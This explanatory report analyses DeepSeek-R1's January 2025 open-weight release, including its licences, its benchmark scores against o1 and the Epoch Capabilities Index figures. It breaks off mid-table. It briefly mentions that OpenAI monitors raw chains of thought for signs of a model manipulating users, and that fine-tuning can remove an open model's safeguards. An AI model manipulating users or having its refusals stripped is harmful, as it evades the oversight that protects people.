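# DeepSeek-R1 and the public capability floor: how far one open release moved it

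## What was released and how an open release can raise the capability floor

DeepSeek-R1 is a large language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce text of its own. The Chinese company DeepSeek released it on 20 January 2025 and described its performance as on par with o1, a model from the American company OpenAI. OpenAI kept o1 on its own servers and sold access to it, while DeepSeek let anyone download R1 for free under a licence that permits almost any use. A week later the share price of the chip maker Nvidia fell sharply, and R1 became the standard example in arguments about whether anyone can control the spread of advanced AI. Those arguments depend on how much this release raised the capability available to everyone, and on whether the rise would have happened anyway.

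DeepSeek is based in Hangzhou. Liang Wenfeng founded it in July 2023 as an offshoot of High-Flyer, a hedge fund he had co-founded eight years earlier. High-Flyer owned and funded DeepSeek. The company had also published its earlier language models for download, so the open release of R1 continued its existing policy.

### What DeepSeek published

A trained language model is a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters. Training adjusts them bit by bit until the model's output is good, after which they can stay fixed. Anyone who has the file of weights can run the model on their own machines and alter it by further training, without asking its developer. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, define an open-weight model as one whose weights are publicly available for download. They reserve "open source" for models released with their other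 essential parts too, such as code and training data, and note that people still disagree about which parts are required.

DeepSeek (2025) announced a "fully open-source model", a technical report, a chat website and a paid programming interface (API) all on the same day. There were eight models in the package. DeepSeek's model card, the document that accompanies the download, lists them with the older models that DeepSeek started from:

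| Released model | Parameters | Starting model | Original licence of the starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 671 billion | DeepSeek-V3-Base | DeepSeek's own |
| R1-Zero | 671 billion | DeepSeek-V3-Base | DeepSeek's own |
| Four small Qwen models | 1.5, 7, 14 and 32 billion | Alibaba's Qwen2.5 series | Apache 2.0 |
| Two small Llama models | 8 and 70 billion | Meta's Llama 3.1 and 3.3 | Meta's Llama licences |

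DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, the experimental forerunner of R1, using only reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers, a rule scores them, and the training program adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. R1-Zero reasoned well but tended to mix English and Chinese in a single answer, and R1 is the version DeepSeek cleaned up for general use. DeepSeek made the six small models by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger one. It took models that Alibaba and Meta had already published and trained them further on 800,000 samples prepared with R1.

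DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT License, a short and very permissive licence common in software. The model card lists commercial use, modification and "distillation for training other LLMs" as permitted uses. In its announcement ("Distill & commercialize freely!"), DeepSeek added that customers could now train their own models on answers bought through the API, which mattered to anyone without the hardware to run R1. Users of the two Llama models also have to consider Meta's original terms. According to the OSAI Index, a database that grades the openness of AI models, DeepSeek had put the weights of V3-Base under a separate licence, while R1, which descends from those weights, was released entirely under MIT. The difference probably matters little in practice, because both models are DeepSeek's own.

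DeepSeek did not release R1's training data. The OSAI Index found nothing in the R1 paper on the data for either stage of training, and Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, which scores the company's disclosures, found no information on how it acquired its data. A later, longer version of the technical report, *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), describes the data for V3-Base only in outline, as 14.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) from web pages and e-books. R1 is therefore an open-weight model as Bengio and colleagues define the term, and DeepSeek's phrase "fully open-source" overstates how open the release was. The missing data is an obstacle to rebuilding R1 from scratch, but not to using it.

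### Base models, reasoning models and o1

V3-Base is a base model, which means it has been trained only to predict the next piece of text. This first stage, called pre-training, takes most of the computing power and gives the model its general knowledge. A base model is awkward to use because it continues a text and has not been trained specifically to answer questions. Developers therefore add a second stage, called post-training, to train it to converse or, in R1's case, to reason.

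A chain of thought is a series of intermediate steps that a model writes out before its final answer. Users already knew that adding "think step by step" to a question improved the answers of ordinary models, and Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, suggested seeing o1 as a specialised extension of that trick. OpenAI trained the model to reason this way. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), reinforcement learning taught o1 to refine its chain of thought, correct its mistakes and try another approach when one was failing. Accuracy rose steadily with the amount of this training and also rose with the time the model spent on a question, so developers had a second way to improve answers by using more computing power. A reasoning model is a model trained in this way to write a long chain of thought before it answers.

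OpenAI hid the raw chain of thought from users and showed them a model-generated summary instead. OpenAI said it hoped to monitor the raw text for signs that a model was manipulating its user, which would work only if nobody had trained the model to make that text look acceptable. It did not want to show customers text without that training. It also cited "competitive advantage". A summary gives rivals much poorer training material than the full reasoning would.

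R1 removed that barrier. DeepSeek trained it to write its reasoning between a pair of markers before the answer, so anyone who ran the model could collect millions of complete chains of thought, and DeepSeek gave written permission to train on them. Outsiders could buy answers from o1, but R1 also gave them the reasoning and the model's weights.

### The capability floor

The capability floor is the best capability available at a given date to anyone who can download and run an open-weight model, without a developer's permission. It is a running maximum. List every open-weight model released up to a date *t*, take each one's score on some test, and keep the highest:

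F(t) = the largest score s among open-weight models released on or before t

If the floor is F just before a new open model is released, a model with score s raises it by s − F, or leaves it unchanged if s is lower than F. The frontier is calculated the same way from all publicly available models, open and closed.

An invented example shows how the sum behaves. Suppose one test, with scores out of 100:

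| Month | Event | Score | Floor afterwards | Rise in the floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | Company P releases open model A | 40 | 40 | – |
| April | Company Q releases open model B | 55 | 55 | 15 |
| July | Company R releases open model C | 50 | 55 | 0 |
| September | Closed model X goes on sale | 65 | 55 | 0 |
| November | Closed model Y goes on sale | 72 | 55 | 0 |
| December | Company P releases open model D | 63 | 63 | 8 |
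| February | Company P deletes D from its website | – | 63 | 0 |

The right starting point for measuring a rise in the floor is whichever open model was already best on the test in question, whoever made it, and it can differ from test to test. Company P will be correct when it announces that D beats P's previous model by 23 points, but the floor rose by only 8, because Company Q had already released an open model that scored 55. Starting from the developer's last model is the most common mistake in judging an open release. It is easy to make with R1 because DeepSeek's own results table compares R1 with V3, but Alibaba had published an open reasoning model, QwQ-32B-Preview, two months before R1 came out.

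The last row is the one that matters for policy. Deleting D does not lower the floor, because by February other people have copies. If a developer withdrew a model within the hour, after only a handful of downloads, the floor might well come down again, but R1 has spread too widely for that. DeepSeek's page on Hugging Face, the main public library of AI models, at one point showed 1.21 million downloads for R1 and 2.58 million for the smallest distilled model. Dell's catalogue on the same site marks R1 as deprecated and warns that Dell may remove it, but that would not affect existing copies. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) concludes that "a wholesale rollback of all existing copies" is impossible once weights are public, and that nobody can ensure that every copy receives a safety update.

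An open model's safeguards are less durable than its capabilities. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on the governance of open-weight models, points out that users can bypass built-in safeguards by fine-tuning the model, which means training it a little further. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that this is true of R1. The capability floor therefore has to include what a model can do after someone has removed its refusals.

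The words "*and run*" in the definition's phrase "anyone who can download *and run*" matter because the released models need very different hardware. DeepSeek stored R1's weights in an eight-bit format, about one byte per parameter, so its 671 billion parameters take up roughly 670 gigabytes. A machine has to hold all of that in fast memory to run the model at a useful speed. Dell's catalogue pairs R1 with a server that has eight top-end processors. A university department or a small company can rent one, but few households own comparable hardware. The 1.5-billion-parameter model runs on a laptop. The floor is therefore lower for people with a laptop than for people with a server, and a single release can move the two floors by different amounts.

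The floor can also be measured by how long open-weight models lag behind closed ones. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, the GitHub user yaroslavvb (2026) calculates this lag as D − T, where D is the open model's release date and T is the earliest date on which any closed model scored at least as high. In the invented example, model D matches a level that closed models passed in September, so the lag is three months, although the model is still nine points below the frontier. In yaroslavvb's data from June 2026, the open model GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the index, matching a closed model from 3.4 months earlier, while the best closed model scored 60. No open model had reached 60 by then, so the lag at that level was still growing.

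The size of the lag also depends on the test. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). In May 2026, it put the average lag since January of that year at four months, or 8 ECI points. On cyber capabilities alone, the lag was six to seven months, according to an October 2026 analysis on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page.

### Why finished weights escape limits on chips

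Governments that want some control over advanced AI have mostly tried to control the chips. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the fullest case for this approach. Training a leading model often takes thousands of specialised chips in a large data centre that uses a lot of electricity, which is hard to hide. Chips are physical objects, so sellers can withhold them. Computing power is easy to measure. A very small number of firms dominate key steps in making the chips, so a rule needs to bind only a few firms. Data, algorithms and trained models have none of these properties. They are "easily shareable", and one person's use of them doesn't leave less for others.

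Limits on chips therefore restrict who can train a model of a given strength and how soon. They also restrict large-scale use, because a service with millions of users needs a great many chips. But they don't restrict copying the finished weights. R1's 670 gigabytes take about an hour and a half to download over a one-gigabit internet connection, and copying them requires none of the chips DeepSeek needed to produce them.

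Chip limits matter a little more for reasoning models, because part of these models' strength comes from long answers. In its own tests, DeepSeek let R1 write up to 32,768 tokens per response. Someone who has the weights but little hardware can run the same model, but only slowly or on few questions at a time. Chip limits can reduce how much reasoning that person gets, but they have much less effect on its quality on any one question, which is what the capability floor measures.

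Sastry and colleagues list progress in algorithms among the things that weaken chip controls, since better methods get the same capability from fewer chips, and they do not present the controls as sufficient. Whether R1 is an example of such progress depends partly on how much it cost.

### Five questions, in order

Judging the release comes down to five questions, and the order matters because each answer feeds into the next.

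1. How far did R1 raise the floor? This takes a test, and the best open model on that test on 19 January 2025.
2. How soon after o1 did it come? A lag has no meaning until somebody has fixed the score at which to measure it, which is why this has to wait for the first answer.
3. What followed? Other developers built derived models, either from R1's weights or by training on its outputs, and some attempted reproductions, meaning that they followed the published method independently to see whether they got the same results. A derived model that beats R1 and is itself open raises the floor again, and R1 deserves part of the credit.
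4. What did it cost? If R1 was cheap to train, many organisations could have made it, and limits on chips would have had to be very tight to stop them all. The stock market seemed to take a view on this in January 2025, and that view needs checking against the figures.
5. What would have happened otherwise?

The last question is the hardest, and marginal risk, the usual standard for open releases, answers only part of it. Bengio and colleagues define marginal risk as the risk a release adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose. Much like the first question, this standard compares R1 with the models people could already get on the day of its release, so it leaves out the models that other companies were about to publish. Suppose, purely for illustration, that another company would have released an equally strong open model in April 2025. R1 would still have raised the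 floor by the full amount in January, but its direct contribution would have been to raise it three months earlier, since by May the floor would have been just as high without it.

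## How far R1 raised publicly available capability

On release day, DeepSeek claimed that R1 performed on par with o1, then the best model on sale. This was true of competition mathematics and competition programming, but R1 was clearly behind on factual knowledge and some practical coding. Over many benchmarks taken together, R1 raised the public capability floor by about two thirds of the distance between the best earlier open model and o1. With other defensible starting points, that share ranges from about a half to three quarters.

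### R1 against o1, test by test

DeepSeek's paper reports scores for both R1 and the 17 December 2024 version of o1 on ten benchmarks. It also includes scores for DeepSeek-V3, the chat model that DeepSeek built on the same base model as R1 and released a few weeks earlier. The scores are percentages, except on Codeforces, which gives contestants a rating similar to those used in chess.

| Benchmark | What the model has to produce | V3 | R1 | o1 | R1 minus o1 |
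|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Numerical answers to problems from an American contest for strong school students | 39.2 | 79.8 | 79.2 | +0.6 |
| MATH-500 | Answers to 500 competition mathematics problems | 90.2 | 97.3 | 96.4 | +0.9 |
| LiveCodeBench | Programs that solve recent contest problems | 36.2 | 65.9 | 63.4 | +2.5 |
| Codeforces | Programs for ten contests from a competitive programming site | 1134 | 2029 | 2061 | −32 |
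| SWE-bench Verified | Repairs to real faults in existing software | 42.0 | 49.2 | 48.9 | +0.3 |
| Aider Polyglot | Edits to code in several programming languages | 49.6 | 53.3 | 61.7 | −8.4 |
| GPQA Diamond | Answers to PhD-level questions in physics, chemistry and biology | 59.1 | 71.5 | 75.7 | −4.2 |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice answers on general knowledge | 88.5 | 90.8 | 91.8 | −1.0 |
| DROP | Answers that depend on reading a long passage | 91.6 | 92.2 | 90.2 | +2.0 |
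| SimpleQA | Short answers on obscure facts | 24.9 | 30.1 | 47.0 | −16.9 |

R1 led on five of the ten benchmarks and trailed on the other five. Its leads were all small, but some of its deficits were larger. Its biggest lead was 2.5 points, on LiveCodeBench, while it trailed by almost 17 points on SimpleQA.

R1 and o1 were about equally good at mathematics and contest programming, and the differences in the table are too small to show which was better. R1's lead of 0.6 percentage points on AIME 2024, which has 30 problems, is less than a fifth of one problem. On Codeforces, R1's rating was 32 points lower, which gives it a 45% chance of beating o1 head to head under the standard chess formula. R1 led by one or two of the 500 tasks on SWE-bench Verified and trailed by about eight of the 198 questions on GPQA Diamond.

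The SimpleQA result shows a limit of reasoning training. A model can work out the answer to a contest problem, but it can give an obscure date only if it learned it in pre-training. R1 got most of its factual knowledge from V3-Base, and it scored only five points above V3. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model without o1's reasoning training, scored 38.2 on the same test, well above both.

Matching o1 also did not always mean matching the best model. In DeepSeek's comparison, R1 matched o1 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, but both trailed Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored 50.8 and is not a reasoning model.

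Small differences between the scores of R1 and o1 are weak evidence of a difference in capability, because DeepSeek did not run o1 itself. Access to o1 from mainland China was difficult, so DeepSeek took the scores from OpenAI's reports. The prompts may have differed, and so may the software around the model, which matters a good deal on SWE-bench. These differences in set-up could easily produce a gap of one or two points.

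DeepSeek had R1 answer each AIME and GPQA question 64 times and reported the average, a measure called pass@1, which estimates the chance that a single answer is right. Averaging removes most of the luck of a single run, but the AIME score still depends on which 30 problems the contest set. Some developers instead report the score from a majority vote over many answers, which is usually higher. R1-Zero reached 77.9% on AIME with single answers and 86.7% when 16 answers voted. Comparing one model's voting score with another's single-answer score can therefore show a gap of about nine points between two equally capable models.

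DeepSeek released R1-Zero alongside R1, and R1-Zero's score is sometimes the better measure of the capability floor. By DeepSeek's figures, R1-Zero scored 75.8 on GPQA Diamond, level with o1, while R1 scored four points lower. Anyone willing to put up with R1-Zero's mixture of English and Chinese therefore had access to o1-level performance on those science questions.

On some tests R1 scored below V3, which was still available, so the floor did not move. V3 scored 86.1 on IF-Eval, which checks whether a model follows instructions about format, and R1 scored 83.3. On a Chinese counterpart of SimpleQA, V3 scored 68.0 and R1 scored 63.7. R1-Zero also scored below V3 on both tests.

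### Problems newer than the training data

Benchmark questions are public, and a model trained on them may repeat the answers without solving anything. DeepSeek tried to prevent this by deleting any training text that shared a ten-word sequence with a test question or its solution. This removed about six million texts in mathematics alone. The mathematics problems in R1's later training all came from competitions held before 2023. DeepSeek admits that its filter can't catch paraphrased questions, and that benchmarks released before 2024 may therefore be contaminated. MATH-500, MMLU and GPQA all use questions from before 2024.

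A better check is to use problems that people wrote after the training data ends. The data for V3-Base stops in July 2024. AIME 2024 took place early that year, so it doesn't qualify. The LiveCodeBench problems do, because they date from August 2024 to January 2025, and R1 was slightly ahead of o1 on them. The Chinese National High School Mathematics Olympiad of 2024 (CNMO) also came after the cutoff. DeepSeek had no o1 score for it, but it did have one for o1-mini, OpenAI's smaller reasoning model:

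| Model | AIME 2024 (before the cutoff) | CNMO 2024 (after the cutoff) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 39.2 | 43.2 | +4.0 |
| o1-mini | 63.6 | 67.6 | +4.0 |
| R1 | 79.8 | 78.8 | −1.0 |

V3 and o1-mini each scored four points higher on CNMO than on AIME, which suggests that CNMO was slightly easier, but R1 scored one point lower. Leaked problems may have raised R1's AIME score by about five points, or the difference may be chance, since both contests are short. R1 beat V3 by 41 points on AIME and by 36 on CNMO, whose problems were newer than the training data, so memorised answers can explain only a small part of the improvement.

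R1 also did well in public votes. On the website Chatbot Arena, visitors ask two anonymous models the same question and choose the better answer. On 24 January 2025, four days after its release, R1 shared first place with o1 and Google's Gemini-Exp-1206, after the site corrected for the length and formatting of the answers. Visitors write their own questions, so developers can't have prepared a model for them. But most visitors probably can't check the answer to a hard technical question, so although the votes are good evidence that people liked R1's answers, they only weakly support the claim that it reasoned as well as o1.

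### Weaknesses that DeepSeek conceded

DeepSeek acknowledged in its paper that R1 could not use tools such as search engines or calculators, and that it was worse than other models at structured output, meaning text in a fixed format that another program can read. These weaknesses matter most for agents, systems in which a model carries out a task over many steps. An agent issues a command in an exact format, reads the result and decides what to do next, so a model that cannot reliably issue the command rarely gets far with the other steps.

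Software engineering was the third weak point. Reinforcement learning needs a score for every answer, and testing a repair to a large program takes a long time, so DeepSeek did little of this training on software tasks. It concedes that R1 was not a huge improvement on V3 at these tasks. R1 beat V3 by 30 points on LiveCodeBench, where a program can test a short solution quickly, but by only 7 on SWE-bench Verified and less than 4 on Aider Polyglot.

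R1 also tended to think for too long about easy questions. It might reason and reply in English when asked something in a language other than English or Chinese. It did worse when the prompt contained worked examples. Many standard benchmark prompts include examples because they help ordinary models, so a tester who reuses such a prompt will underestimate R1, which is why DeepSeek rewrote several of them.

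R1's improvement on publicly available capability was very large on tasks where a rule or quick test could check the answer, modest in practical software work, and close to zero in following formatting instructions. A single figure for the improvement therefore averages over very different changes.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index combines benchmarks

Averaging the percentages is a poor way to summarize R1's improvement in one number. R1 gained 41 points over V3 on AIME and only 7 on MATH-500, mostly because V3 had already scored 90 on MATH-500, which left room for a gain of about 10 at most. R1 still made nearly three quarters fewer errors than V3 on MATH-500, getting 2.7% of the answers wrong compared with V3's 9.8%.

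The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) deals with this by fitting a curve. Every model gets one number for its capability, C. Every benchmark gets two, a difficulty D and a slope a, which describes how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The expected score is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 135 and a slope of 0.2. A model with a capability of 135 would score 50%, one at 140 would score 73%, and one at 130 would score 27%. Near the top of the curve, a large gain in capability adds only a few percentage points. The fitting program searches for the values of capability (C), difficulty (D) and slope (a) that give predicted scores closest to all the known scores at once.

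By the same formula, the two gains in mathematics were more alike than they looked. Solving it for a(C − D) gives ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the score. On this scale, R1 gained 1.8 over V3 on AIME and 1.4 on MATH-500.

Fitting all the scores together also allows comparisons between models that were never tested on the same benchmarks, provided that other models' scores link those benchmarks. An early model from 2023 and a reasoning model from 2026 can therefore appear on one scale. But the index reflects only what its benchmarks measure, and a model with few published scores gets either a very uncertain number or none.

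The scale is arbitrary, and two models' scores fix its unit. In both of the tables that Epoch AI has published with its comparisons of open and closed models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet from June 2024 scores exactly 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 from August 2025 scores exactly 150. Because the zero point is arbitrary, differences between scores are meaningful, but ratios aren't. Dividing R1's 137.97 by V3's 132.34 therefore doesn't show that R1 was 4% more capable.

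### The size of the step

The calculation takes three scores. The first belongs to the best open model on 19 January 2025, which on this index was DeepSeek-V3. The others belong to R1 and to o1, which had the highest score of any model on sale at the time. Epoch AI's table of October 2025 has all three, and so does Epoch AI's later table of May 2026, which makes it possible to do the sum twice:

| | October 2025 table | May 2026 table |
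|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 132.34 | 133.13 |
| R1 | 137.97 | 139.86 |
| o1 | 140.74 | 142.83 |
| Rise in the floor (R1 minus V3) | 5.63 | 6.73 |
| Gap to o1 before R1 (o1 minus V3) | 8.40 | 9.70 |
| Gap to o1 after R1 (o1 minus R1) | 2.77 | 2.97 |
| Share of the gap that R1 closed | 67% | 69% |

The last row is the rise divided by the earlier gap (5.63 / 8.40 = 0.67). On the October figures, the floor rose by 5.6 points, just over a quarter of the distance between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. The leading companies took almost fourteen months to cover that distance.

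The October table gives o1 separate scores at two settings for how long it thinks before answering, and the figures here use the medium setting. At the high setting, o1 scored 140.56, which would put R1's share at 68%. It is odd that o1 scored lower with more thinking, and the most likely explanation is noise in the index.

Going back a few months puts the step in proportion. In the summer of 2024 there was almost no gap. Epoch AI notes that Meta's open model Llama 3.1-405B was on par with the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, until OpenAI released o1-mini. The gap that R1 mostly closed was only four months old:

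| Date | Release | Best closed model | Best open model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 July 2024 | Llama 3.1-405B (open) | 130.00 | 129.73 | 0.3 |
| 12 September 2024 | o1-mini (closed) | 136.75 | 129.73 | 7.0 |
| 17 December 2024 | o1 (closed) | 140.74 | 130.13 | 10.6 |
| 26 December 2024 | DeepSeek-V3 (open) | 140.74 | 132.34 | 8.4 |
| 20 January 2025 | R1 (open) | 140.74 | 137.97 | 2.8 |

OpenAI's reasoning models had moved the frontier further ahead of open models, and R1 raised the floor enough to close most of that gap. The frontier, meaning the most capable model anyone could pay to use, was the same on 21 January as on 19 January, but people could now download a model close to it.

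### Which earlier model to subtract

V3 is the correct baseline for measuring what R1's release on 20 January changed, since anyone could already download V3 the day before. But V3 was only 25 days old, it came from the same company, and R1 is V3's base model with further training. Anyone assessing the effect of DeepSeek's open releases that winter should treat the two models as one effort and use the best open model from another developer as the baseline.

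On the October figures, the baseline was Phi-4, a small Microsoft model, at 130.13. Measured from there, the floor rose 7.84 points to 137.97, and DeepSeek closed 74% of the gap to o1. The choice of Phi-4 hardly matters because several other open models had almost the same score, including Llama 3.1-405B at 129.73 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B at 129.71. No other open model in the table that predates R1 comes near V3.

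Licensing is also a reason to measure R1's gain from Phi-4 rather than V3. Epoch AI classes V3 as open with restricted use and R1 as open without restriction. A company that accepted only unrestricted licences could not use V3 in January 2025, and its best available model was Phi-4. For that company, R1 raised the floor by 7.8 points, compared with 5.6 points when measured from V3.

QwQ-32B-Preview, Alibaba's open reasoning model of November 2024, is harder to place. Epoch AI lists it in both tables but gives it no ECI score in either, so the index doesn't show whether it was above or below V3. Leaving it out means assuming it was below V3.

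A generous assumption shows how much this could matter. Suppose that QwQ-32B-Preview had been as good as o1-preview, an early version of o1 from September 2024 that scored 134.62. It was a small model with 32 billion parameters, and its name marks it as a preview, so this is probably too kind to it. Even then R1 would have raised the floor by more than three points:

| Best open model before R1 | Score | Rise in the floor | Share of the gap to o1 closed |
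|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 132.34 | 5.6 | 67% |
| Phi-4, counting V3 and R1 as one effort | 130.13 | 7.8 | 74% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview, if it equalled o1-preview | 134.62 | 3.4 | 55% |

QwQ-32B-Preview deserves more weight on mathematics than it gets in a general index, because reasoning training helps most in mathematics. R1 beat V3 by 41 points on AIME, and that margin is therefore the most R1 could have raised the floor on that test. Wherever QwQ-32B-Preview had already passed V3, part of the rise had happened in November.

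### How certain the figures are

ECI scores look exact to two decimal places, but they are uncertain by several points. In its May 2026 table Epoch AI gives a confidence interval for each model:

| Model | Score | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 133.13 | 130.21 to 137.90 |
| R1 | 139.86 | 137.43 to 145.18 |
| o1 | 142.83 | 139.83 to 148.65 |

The top of V3's interval is slightly above the bottom of R1's, and the intervals for R1 and o1 overlap a great deal, but these overlaps are not a reason to doubt the rise. Epoch AI calculates the intervals with a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws benchmark scores at random from the full set, allowing repeats, and refits the whole index to each draw. Some draws push every strong model up together. All three intervals reach about five points above the score and only about three below, which suggests that much of the uncertainty is shared in this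 way. Shared uncertainty affects where the models stand on the scale much more than the distance between them.

The uncertainty of R1's 6.7-point rise over V3 should be measured by subtracting V3's score from R1's within each draw and looking at the spread of the differences. Epoch AI compares open and closed models this way. The table gives only separate intervals, which aren't enough to calculate the precise uncertainty. The rise itself is hardly in doubt, given the very large gains on individual benchmarks. It is much less certain that R1 was behind o1 on the index, because that gap is only three points.

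The second trap is comparing scores from before and after a rescaling. Epoch AI refits the index as new scores arrive, which can move everything except the two fixed points at 130 and 150. DeepSeek's May 2025 update of R1 scores 139.63 in the October 2025 table and 142.19 in the later one. Comparing the original R1's score in the first table with the update's score in the second gives an improvement of 4.2 points, but the improvement is only 1.7 points within the first table and 2.3 within the second.

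Some models' scores changed much more between the two tables. Kimi K2, an open model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2025, scored 134.84 in the first table, three points below R1, and 140.60 in the second, slightly above R1. Part of the overall change in scores comes from a new method, which gives each model one score for all its thinking settings. Any subtraction should therefore use numbers from a single table. R1's share of the gap was 67% in the first table and 69% in the second, and that agreement is a better reason to trust the share than the scores' decimal places are.

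Readers can make a similar mistake with the name R1, because DeepSeek used it for both the January model and the stronger May update. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, tested the May version when it evaluated DeepSeek's models. Those results are weak evidence of how capable the January release was.

Public benchmarks probably overstate how close R1 came to o1. Epoch AI reports evidence that open models do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks, whose questions developers can't see. A plausible reason is that makers of open models tune them harder to the public tests. If this was true of R1, its real gap with o1 was greater than three points.

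### Whether R1 was useful in practice

SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, objected in August 2026 that R1 did well on tests but was of little use. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write that "no one actually used R1 to do any economically valuable work". They contrast it with GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, two open models from 2026 that can do many of the coding and agent tasks that customers pay Anthropic for.

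Their own measurements are also less favorable to R1 than Epoch AI's. They divide the history of language models into eras and choose a few benchmarks to represent each. They ran most of the tests themselves, using the software and settings of the time for the open models. A model's score is the plain average of its benchmark results, each scaled so that the era's best result is 100. On this measure R1 was 12.1 points behind at the start of the reasoning era, and the gap that o1 had opened closed only with the May 2025 update, which scored 78.

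The 12.1-point gap and Epoch AI's gap of three ECI points are on different scales, so their sizes can't be compared directly, but they still lead to different conclusions about whether R1 had nearly caught up. The choice of tests may explain some of the difference. The reasoning-era set includes Humanity's Last Exam, a set of esoteric PhD-level questions, and R1's worst result against o1 in DeepSeek's own table was on obscure facts. Because the average covers only a few benchmarks, one such test affects it heavily. Cloutier and colleagues also acknowledge that their choice of benchmarks was partly subjective.

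The claim that nobody used R1 for valuable work is made in passing, with no figures on use, but it fits the weaknesses DeepSeek conceded. The valuable work in question is mostly coding by agents, which needs tool use, reliable formats and skill with large programs, and R1 was poor or unremarkable at all three. Few companies would have built a coding agent on it when Claude 3.5 Sonnet was slightly better at repairing software and did not need to write out a long chain of thought first.

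But much the same was true of o1. Cloutier and colleagues date successful coding agents from the general release of Anthropic's Claude Code in May 2025, four months after R1. When R1 came out, there was little paid agent work for any model, open or closed. The objection fairly describes the whole first generation of reasoning models, so it shouldn't be held against R1 alone.

R1 most likely had real but limited commercial use, with very little of it in the agent work that later earned the most money. People downloaded R1 more than a million times, Dell listed it in its catalogue, and other developers used its outputs to train their own models. None of this measures economic value, since a download may lead to nothing and a catalogue entry shows only that Dell expected some demand. Still, it would be surprising if so many copies had produced no paid work at all, for example in tutoring or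 in solving mathematical and programming problems.

The objection also matters less for some purposes than for others. R1 raised the capability floor whether or not people used it. Low use would be decisive for an estimate of the release's economic effect but only mildly reassuring for an estimate of risk, since a person with a harmful project needs the model to be good at that project, regardless of whether businesses found it convenient.

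### How far open models have since passed R1

R1 was the best open model on the index for about four months. Qwen3-235B-A22B, which Alibaba released in April 2025, came within 0.2 points of it in Epoch AI's May 2026 table, and DeepSeek's own update then passed it on 28 May. All the scores below come from that table, so they can be compared:

| Open model | Released | ECI | Above the original R1 |
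|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | January 2025 | 139.86 | – |
| R1, May update | May 2025 | 142.19 | 2.3 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B Thinking | July 2025 | 145.81 | 6.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 146.46 | 6.6 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 148.22 | 8.4 |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 151.60 | 11.7 |

Kimi K2.6 is 8.8 points above o1 and slightly above GPT-5. In the fifteen months after R1, the floor rose nearly twice as much as R1 had raised it, but that took five models in this table, and the largest single step was 3.6 points, against 6.7 for R1. Open models have also improved at the things R1 did badly. In August 2026, Cloutier and colleagues found that Kimi K3 scored higher than Anthropic's closed model Claude Fable 5 on a set of agent tasks that includes software engineering and web research, although they still preferred Fable for their daily work.

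## How long after o1 an open equivalent arrived

OpenAI launched o1 in stages between September and December 2024, so R1 came out 34, 46 or 130 days later, depending on the version of o1. On Epoch AI's index, R1 scored higher than the early versions and slightly lower than the finished one. Users of open models therefore waited a little over four months for a model that matched the first reasoning models, and about seven months for one that scored as high as the finished o1.

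### The order of events

| Date | Event | Days before R1 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 September 2024 | OpenAI puts o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini on sale | 130 |
| 20 November 2024 | DeepSeek opens R1-Lite-Preview on its chat website, without weights | 61 |
| 5 December 2024 | OpenAI puts the finished o1 into ChatGPT | 46 |
| 17 December 2024 | OpenAI offers o1 through its API | 34 |
| 20 December 2024 | OpenAI announces o3, the successor to o1, but doesn't yet sell it | 31 |
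| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek releases the weights of R1 | 0 |

If the question is how fast a rival could follow, the count should start on 12 September, when outsiders first saw that this kind of training worked. For comparing R1 with the finished o1, 17 December is better, because DeepSeek's results table and Epoch AI's scores both use the o1 version of that date. The 46-day figure counts from 5 December and so compares R1 with an earlier version, which OpenAI trained further before 17 December and which neither source covers.

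The claim that DeepSeek matched o1 in four months combines the release date of the September preview with the scores of the December model, which was six points better than the preview on the October 2025 index.

R1-Lite-Preview appeared 69 days after o1-preview. DeepSeek said it matched o1-preview on two mathematics tests and promised an open release later. Nobody could download it, so it didn't raise the capability floor, but it shows that DeepSeek had a working reasoning model within ten weeks. Alibaba released QwQ-32B-Preview, which people could download, on 28 November, 77 days after o1-preview. Under the last section's generous assumption that QwQ-32B-Preview was as good as o1-preview, it was the first open equivalent.

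### Matching scores instead of names

The lag between two named models is a reliable measure only to the extent that the models are equally capable. The usual remedy is to find the first closed model that scored at least as high as the open model and count the days between their releases.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) puts R1's lag at 130 days, using the Progress Index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, which scores models from different years on a common scale. That dates the lag from 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, so on this index one of those two models was already as good as R1.

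Epoch AI's scores lead to a different model:

| Model | Released | ECI, October 2025 table | ECI, May 2026 table |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 12 September 2024 | 134.62 | 135.97 |
| o1-mini | 12 September 2024 | 136.75 | 136.68 |
| o1 | 17 December 2024 | 140.74 | 142.83 |
| R1 | 20 January 2025 | 137.97 | 139.86 |

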